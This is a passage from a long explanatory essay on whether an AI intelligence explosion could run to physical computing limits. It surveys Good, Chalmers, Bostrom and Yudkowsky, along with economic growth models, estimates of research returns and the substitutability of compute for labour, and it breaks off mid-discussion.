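# Could an intelligence explosion run to the physical limits of computation, and how fast would it be?

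## The argument that machine intelligence could run away

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, in an essay published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

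Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument leaves one step implicit: the process has to repeat, with the first machine building a second and the second building a third. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term very broadly, including to cases where humans still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon dwindle. The breadth is sensible, because repetition alone guarantees very little. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the second 1.5, and every later gain is half the one before. The scores then continue 1.75, 1.875 and so on, always rising but never reaching 2.

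Some people have extended Good's argument to claim that only physical limits would stop the process, and that takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability) would therefore be fast. This inference is questionable, because how far a process can go doesn't determine how quickly it gets there, and a higher limit normally takes longer to reach.

A second argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the speed explosion, usually joins the two. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computers double in speed with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. These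 times add up to four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit within that period.

Chalmers says that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but he still thinks the argument gives some reason to believe that both might reach whatever limits physics sets, since human brains are unlikely to be near them. The arithmetic assumes that the hundredth doubling takes no more thought than the first, and that everything else in the design cycle, including chip factories, speeds up along with the designers. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 page as obsolete.

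### The argument as premises

Chalmers also wrote the intelligence explosion down in a form that makes it easier to see where to disagree. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. AI++ is his term for superintelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each carries the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning roughly that no disaster or ban gets in the way:

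1. Someone will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose both timescales to be conservative, and thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the step from AI+ to AI++. In 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

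The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which rests on a principle about successive generations of machines. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. Because humans designed the first machine, the new machine is also more intelligent than its designer. The same reasoning then applies to the successor. Prinz (2013) restates the principle as the expectation that intelligence of any degree n will eventually be followed by intelligence of degree n+1.

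The words "eventually" and "n+1" leave open how long each step takes and how large it is. "Whatever n is" cannot be strictly true if physics sets a ceiling, which Chalmers grants, but his conclusion only needs the steps to continue, at a decent size, until AI++. Someone could therefore accept all three premises of the argument most often cited for the runaway claim and still think that progress stalls far above any human level and far below what physics allows.

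A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they already have to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back enormously, or people (or their machine successors) could decide that an explosion would be bad and forbid the research. He limits the definition to unused capacities because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be close to trivial. In a footnote, he leaves open whether a shortage of resources might count as a defeater or might show that the capacity was never there. A good part of the present dispute is about systems that raise this question, such as one that could design its successor if it had a hundred times more chips.

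The argument also simplifies by assuming one scale on which any two systems' intelligence can be compared, and by not counting extra speed as extra intelligence. A program that thinks like an average person but a thousand times faster is still AI, not AI+. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls the assumptions about growth "scientifically implausible" and holds that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom answers the case for scepticism.

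### What counts as fast

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the terms for takeoff speed, measured by the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other writers define the terms differently, so quite a few disagreements about fast takeoff shrink once both sides say how long they mean. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades, so a six-month takeoff is "moderate" to Bostrom and "fast" to them.

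Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, sets out his reasoning. By definition, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Bostrom argues that effort will rise when the system reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. It will rise much faster, he argues, after "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He expects recalcitrance to fall over the same period, or at least not to grow much.

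The guide does not accept this argument, mainly because rising effort does not show that crossover is close. It gives the example of Google making search 10% faster. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their hours searching, the next improvement arrives only about 0.05% faster. This feedback loop is real but far too weak to matter. Many tools help a little in making better tools, but an explosion needs one that does most of that work.

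### Why people argue about it now

No such tool was in sight for most of the argument's history, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, argues that one may be close. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They expect AI systems to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite Anthropic's count that AI completed 1% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. They conclude that an explosion that compresses years of progress into months is possible, but that the evidence for it is preliminary and partly mixed. Diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that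 resist automation, or slow steps such as long training runs could each hold it back, and they judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold. Some of the coverage was less careful. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, where the paper has "could". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that some observers see the start of Good's loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to spreadsheets replacing paper.

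### Units, and three loops

The modern debate uses a few units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.7 by 1.2. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Going from a thousand chips to ten thousand is one OOM, and ten OOMs are a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Say a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, then its researchers find a method that gets the same result with half as many operations. With the same chips, the company can now do what used to take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so its effective compute has doubled.

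More efficient software can also mean more AI workers, because halving the computation needed per token (a fragment of a word) doubles the number of workers the same chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which can stand in for a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies employ thousands. No company has such an AI workforce yet, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would take no more computation to run than today's.

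Ord remarks that models built on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the workers become more numerous but not more intelligent, and that an intelligence explosion proper still needs to be modelled. He regards the existing models as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming smarter. Even so, a great many mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher does.

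AI can feed back into its own improvement through hardware as well as software. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three such loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds a better training algorithm, the next model is trained with it, and that model finds a better algorithm still. The main delay is the training run, which takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. It designs a chip that does more FLOP per second, factories print that chip, and the AI running on it designs the next one. Refitting factories and printing a new stock of chips takes many months. In the chip production loop, robots build more factories to make existing chip designs, the extra chips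 run more AI, and the AI designs better robots to build more factories. Each new factory takes years to build.

Forethought expects the loops to start in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows. Chip-making know-how, by contrast, often passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, and robotics has progressed slowly. Software alone might produce an explosion. If it can't, software and chip technology together might, and failing that, all three loops might. Each fallback would start more gradually than the one before it. Because nobody can build a chip factory in days, a takeoff that is fast by Bostrom's standard has to begin with software.

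### Five links that can break

The claim that AI will quickly reach the physical limits of computation combines five claims, any one of which can be false even if the other four are true.

1. The loop accelerates. Easy discoveries tend to go first, so each generation has to add research ability faster than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, and the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use lie above it, with error bars that mostly reach below.

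2. Each turn of the loop can be made short. The time for one turn, from an AI system to its improved successor, is the generation time. If every turn takes a year, no takeoff of more than one turn fits into a week, however large the gains.

3. The ceiling is far above human level. Forethought puts it many OOMs up for all three loops, with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress nears computational and physical limits, and that how much progress is possible before then is uncertain.

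4. More computation buys more ability. Effective compute counts operations, and what people care about is what a system can do with them. Ten thousand times more computation might transform mathematics and add only a few days to a reliable weather forecast.

5. Ability arrives faster than the world can respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one arm at a time. In computer security, by contrast, defenders might keep pace with attackers. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give people more time.

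Forethought describes scenarios in which an intelligence explosion starts fast but doesn't go very far, or starts slowly but goes much further. In one, a software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude because further progress has to wait for chips and factories. In another, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress on their own, so progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024. It becomes extremely fast only much later, because the limits on the full industrial loop are so remote. A more distant limit gives an accelerating process more time to speed up, so its top speed can be higher, but it only prolongs a process that isn't accelerating.

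## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Whether progress accelerates once machines design machines depends on a race between better researchers and harder discoveries.

We can't use Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance to predict how this race turns out unless we know how both quantities change. Suppose a machine is past crossover and does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimization power. If recalcitrance stays the same, the machine's intelligence grows by a constant percentage each year. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, intelligence rises by the same number of points each year, which is a shrinking percentage. The percentage rises only if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom thought it probably would, but he argued this from examples rather than measurements.

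*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment. A mind can use its thinking to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which can then do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduces it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to by splitting uranium atoms. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The same return per cycle can therefore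 produce growth a thousand times faster if the cycle is short enough.

Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium doesn't think. He uses k to sort three positions on AI:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Most search problems need exponentially more computation for each further step, so a machine that invests its work in itself soon gets almost nothing back.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries, and it grows roughly exponentially. AI would raise that growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
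- In an "explosion", k is far above 1. Humans could never reinvest the gains from farming or science in bigger brains or faster neurons, and an AI could.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his main proposal is that everyone should write down the curve of returns they expect from self-improvement, so that historical evidence can rule out some of the curves. Economists already had an equation that could be used for this.

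### The standard model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is fading.

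Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The pair finish it in a month and a half, and with the same 50% increase in difficulty, the next doubling takes about five weeks. If difficulty keeps rising by 50% per doubling, the toy model fits infinitely many doublings into a total of eight months.

Discoveries get harder in both versions. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so progress fades only if the next doubling takes more than twice as many papers. The example also shows that whether recalcitrance rises or falls can depend on how progress is measured. In the version that speeds up, the first doubling adds one unit of efficiency and takes two papers, while the second adds two units and takes three papers, so a doubling gets harder even though each unit gets easier.

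The general version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of growth in the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in AI.) Let A be the efficiency of the software and E the research effort at a given moment. Then

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

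where θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two letters are the frictions.

λ (lambda) covers duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because people repeat each other's work or wait for each other. Economists call this stepping on toes.

β (beta) covers ideas getting harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

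With human researchers, a company has to keep hiring to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate. For each doubling of efficiency A, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). If λ is 1 and β is 2, the company needs four times as many researchers for each doubling. The ratio λ/β, called r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles. In this example, r is 0.5.

Next, replace the humans with AI. The amount of AI labour is the stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them, so E = c × A, with c constant if nobody adds chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

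growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The threshold is at r = 1 because r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. In Jones's model, a fixed population of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth, but here the population of researchers grows with the ideas.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table is for an initial doubling time of one month and no duplicated effort (λ = 1), so the factor is 2^(1/r − 1). The rows for r = 0.7 and r = 3 are Forethought's cases, and the other two use the same formula.

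| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same time | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 |
| 3 | 37% less | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

The row for r = 1 is ordinary exponential growth, like that of a reactor with a constant k above 1. Yudkowsky's threshold, k = 1, separates growth from decline, while the economists' threshold, r = 1, separates growth that speeds up from growth that slows down. r is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, but Forethought suggests that people might keep progress close to exponential by restricting AI research when it alarms them and easing the restrictions when it moves too slowly, much as governments did with COVID restrictions.

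Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. At r = 0.7, the five doublings take ten months and make the software about 30 times more efficient. If the first doubling took six months instead of one, a loop with r = 1.2 would need about two years for the same five doublings, even though each would be faster than the last. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the pace depends just as much on how long the first doubling takes. Duplicated effort also weakens the acceleration. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 3, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%.

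For any r above 1, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The usual view is that the curve may fit a long stretch of the growth in efficiency and then stop fitting, just as an exponential curve fits a population's growth only until overcrowding slows it.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models the slowdown by lowering r by a fixed amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten OOMs away, or about 33 doublings. Progress speeds up for only the first five or six doublings, and each later one takes longer than the last. The straight-line decline is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could overstate or understate the slowdown. If it is roughly right,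 a distant ceiling doesn't mean that progress accelerates for most of the way there.

Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses r for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, which equals 1 + λ − β. Both versions have a threshold of 1, since the exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but away from the threshold the two values can differ. For example, when λ = 1 and β = 2, the ratio is 0.5 and Ord's exponent is 0, and both describe the same linear growth. A ratio of 0 would instead mean that no amount of research achieves anything.

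### What the estimates rest on

Nobody can yet measure r for a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate it from research done by humans. They count how many times efficiency doubled in some field and divide by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled four times, r is 1.5.

The best data come from chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, studies Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate the rating gain from each improvement. They also know how many rating points a faster computer adds, so the paper can convert rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 99 points as one doubling. It measures research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of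 0.15, which is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against a runaway.

The other fields in the study are computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), linear programming, and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true). For each field, the researchers had a single output figure, the average growth in efficiency over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing. The central estimates are 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solvers. All are above 1, but none significantly so, and Epoch puts more weight on chess. The vision estimate is also based on the cost of training a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate on the amount of data it needs, but calculating how many more AI workers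 an efficiency gain allows requires the cost of running a system.

Other kinds of research give very different values. Epoch puts r for the whole US economy at about 0.25, while an earlier estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues was 0.32. Forethought cites a historical figure of about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be somewhat too high. The hardware figures are based on research spending, which covers equipment as well as labour, so a figure for labour alone would be lower.

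Forethought's first estimate for AI software adjusts the field-by-field numbers by judgement. Eth and Davidson allow up to a doubling for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning and tools, and plausibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. This gives them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and their scenario holds it fixed. The threshold for acceleration, 1, is the midpoint of this range in proportional terms, so the estimate leaves the question of acceleration almost entirely open.

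In Forethought's later paper, the range is 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, after adjustments for scarce computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates, at least initially, at about 60%. That figure depends mostly on the choice of endpoints. They spread the probability evenly over proportional changes, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2, and about 58% of the probability lies above 1. If the lower end were 0.2, the chance would be about 44%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

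Chan and colleagues take their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI. The estimates cover computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval is entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from about 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

To turn these estimates into a speed, Chan and colleagues average the frictions across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

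The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is the opposite of stepping on toes, and Ord's account of Jones's model allows λ to be at most 1. There may be too little data to estimate the two frictions separately. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same ratio leaves r unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Progress would still accelerate, but the timing depends on a parameter that nobody has measured well.

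### Why the data are weak

Ho and Whitfill criticize estimates like their own, first because research effort is hard to measure. A count of language-model publications leaves out work in other fields that language models depend on. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by computer vision. But adding every vision paper would overstate the effort, since most of them have nothing to do with language.

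They also measured effort by one company's resources. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If computing power gets a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, r comes out just under 1. The estimate of r for the same technology is therefore about 1.9 when effort is measured by publications and about 1 when it is measured by OpenAI's staff and computing power. The company figure has the opposite flaw of ignoring academic research. That research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

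Output is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) may have sped up progress.

We would have reason to doubt the equation even with perfect data. Jones meant it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but people debating software progress apply it to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation also counts researchers but ignores how intelligent they are, and even unlimited copies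 of GPT-2, OpenAI's rather incoherent 2019 language model, would probably not discover much.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from existing statistics, and they propose experiments. One would isolate how much software progress comes from better training data, because a large share would make a software explosion less likely. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. A third would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI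 researchers. Reporting would be cheaper than experiments, and it would replace guesses such as the two-thirds weight above.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad sees diminishing returns as a reason to reject the idea of runaway self-improvement altogether. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on, so we should expect growth to slow. He thinks anyone who predicts long-lasting acceleration needs unusually strong evidence. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as with chess ratings.

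The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. They do whenever β is above 0, which is compatible with an r of 3. To show that progress fades, Thorstad would need to show that β is larger than λ, meaning that problems get harder faster than the AI workforce grows. Chip research has needed far more effort over time to keep up the same rate of progress, yet its estimated r is the highest of any field discussed here. But if AI research behaves like the US economy, with an r near 0.3, Thorstad is right by a wide margin.

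His point about linear gains is harder to answer, because it concerns the step from efficiency to research labour. Twice as many AI researchers mean twice the effort, whatever theory of intelligence is right. But when better software produces a smarter researcher instead of a second copy, nobody knows how much research labour that adds. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour grows in proportion to efficiency, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". If it grows only with the logarithm of efficiency, as chess ratings do, each doubling of efficiency adds a fixed amount of research labour, while the next doubling gets harder by a constant factor. Progress then fades for any β above 0, which is essentially Yudkowsky's fizzle.

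The proportional assumption could also err in the other direction, since smarter systems might add more effort than it allows. So Thorstad's argument doesn't show that a loop based on more copies must fade, only that treating it as a model of growing intelligence requires a further assumption. He is also right that the evidence is thin for so large a claim, since r could plausibly be 0.5 or 2.

### Several loops at once

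All the estimates so far treat AI software as if it had to sustain its own improvement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models many sectors linked by a technological loop, in which research or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Software and chips, for example, improve each other. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

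Two loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can therefore sustain it together. In a much cruder version of the idea, software research has an r of 0.8, close to the chess estimate, and AI does all of it. Doubling AI labour then yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, so progress fades. If AI also does 5% of chip research, and chip research has its historical r of 7, that adds roughly 5% of 7, or 0.35 doublings of hardware. AI labour is the product of chips and software efficiency, so the doublings add up to 1.15, above the threshold of 1. The 7 is probably too high for this purpose, but even an r of 5 for hardware would bring the total to 1.05.

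Davidson, Halperin and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on this kind of model, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. Both figures depend on estimates of r and share the weaknesses of those estimates.

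They also make the runaway claim depend less on software alone, but they imply a slower takeoff, since six years is far longer than a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as automation of the rest advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but point out that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will constrain progress.

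## Computing power, experiments and the speed-up measured so far

Jones's equation counts only researchers. AI research also uses computing power, because researchers usually test a training method by training a model with it. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for their experiments, or 100 chips each. It then adds 899,000 AI researchers who are as good as the human ones. The workforce has grown 900-fold but the number of chips hasn't changed, so each researcher now has a ninth of a chip. Most of them can only think about experiments while they wait for chips.

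How much faster this company's research would go is perhaps the most disputed question about the software loop, since the loop by definition uses only existing chips. If extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips, software can improve only about as fast as factories produce chips, and takeoff takes years.

### How well thinking replaces chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like lorries and drivers. At a σ of 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, just as a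 haulier who hires more drivers without buying more lorries delivers nothing extra.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is labour (human and AI together), and γ is the weight of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table shows the factor by which research effort rises as labour grows, with computing power fixed and both inputs weighted equally. The values 0.89 and 2.58 are estimates from Whitfill and Wu's data.

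| σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises 900-fold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 1.40 | 15 | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 240 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 300 | no limit |

With poor substitution (σ = 0.5), 900 times the labour only doubles research effort, and adding even more researchers would barely raise it further. With easy substitution (σ = 2), the same labour increases research effort 240-fold. But when labour only doubles, the two cases differ by less than 10%. The increases observed so far are all closer to a doubling than to a 900-fold jump, which is a large part of why this dispute is hard to settle.

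Any σ below 1 makes the inputs complements and caps what labour can do alone, but the table shows that the size of the cap varies widely. At σ = 0.5 the cap is a factor of two. At σ = 0.89 it is around 300, which is effectively no cap for the first few years.

The elasticity changes how high r must be for progress to speed up. The threshold was 1 when research effort depended only on researchers. If σ is 1 and labour and computing power have equal weights, doubling labour gives only half a doubling of research effort, so r must be above 2. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, r must be above 3. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 used by Chan and colleagues would be too low in both cases.

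When σ isn't 1, the threshold moves as labour grows. With σ at 2, labour matters increasingly, and after a 900-fold increase the threshold falls back to about 1.03. With σ at 0.5, the same increase leaves researchers so short of chips that another 1% of labour adds only about 0.001% to research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an unending acceleration requires discoveries to get easier as software improves (a negative β). They find this implausible because a fixed staff of humans could then cause an explosion.

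A low r matters less if the initial speed-up is large. Thirty times the research effort would compress a year of progress into about 12 days if no work were duplicated. If r were too low to sustain that pace, progress would start to slow immediately, but from a faster pace than any seen before.

### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper over the decade while researchers' pay did not fall, so a company that could easily replace researchers' work with computing power should have bought much more of it per employee. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the amount per employee roughly triples with a σ of 0.5, rises tenfold with a σ of 1, and rises about 380-fold with a σ of 2.58.

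The first version of their model uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, chips and researchers are strong substitutes, and a software explosion looks at least possible.

The second version assumes that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to inform. A test that taught researchers something about GPT-2 may teach them little about a model trained with thousands of times more computation. So this version replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its leading models. This gives a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of the lorries and drivers.

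Both versions describe the same shift in laboratory budgets from wages towards computing. One version treats the laboratories as buying computation. Its price was falling, and buying so much more of it suggests that it was replacing people. The other treats them as buying frontier experiments, whose price rose faster than wages because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Since the laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments despite the rising price, they probably couldn't replace them with more researchers.

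Choosing between the two versions isn't easy. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but they point out that if it were right, adding the size of the training runs to the regression shouldn't change the result, and doing so changes it completely. The second version has a worse problem. They had no record of research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

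Even the one-third figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The definitions may differ, and an error in the figure does no harm if it is the same factor every year. But when two estimates for the same company and year are this far apart, there is little reason to trust that the ratio held steady for a decade.

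The sample has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. With only the data from 2020 onwards, the first version gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values above or below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, it gives 0.89. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters most in their theory. Both later became co-authors of the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings on this point inconclusive.

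### Getting more out of the same chips

The sceptical case doesn't depend on the regression. However clever the researchers are, someone eventually has to test their ideas, and testing the most important ones takes a lot of computing power. Chan and colleagues list several ways round this, some more convincing than others.

One reply is that researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that spends as much on research computing as on training can run one frontier-sized experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are informative enough, the company can run a thousand of them. But laboratories already do this, and a constant advantage from small experiments changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. The reply works only if researchers keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

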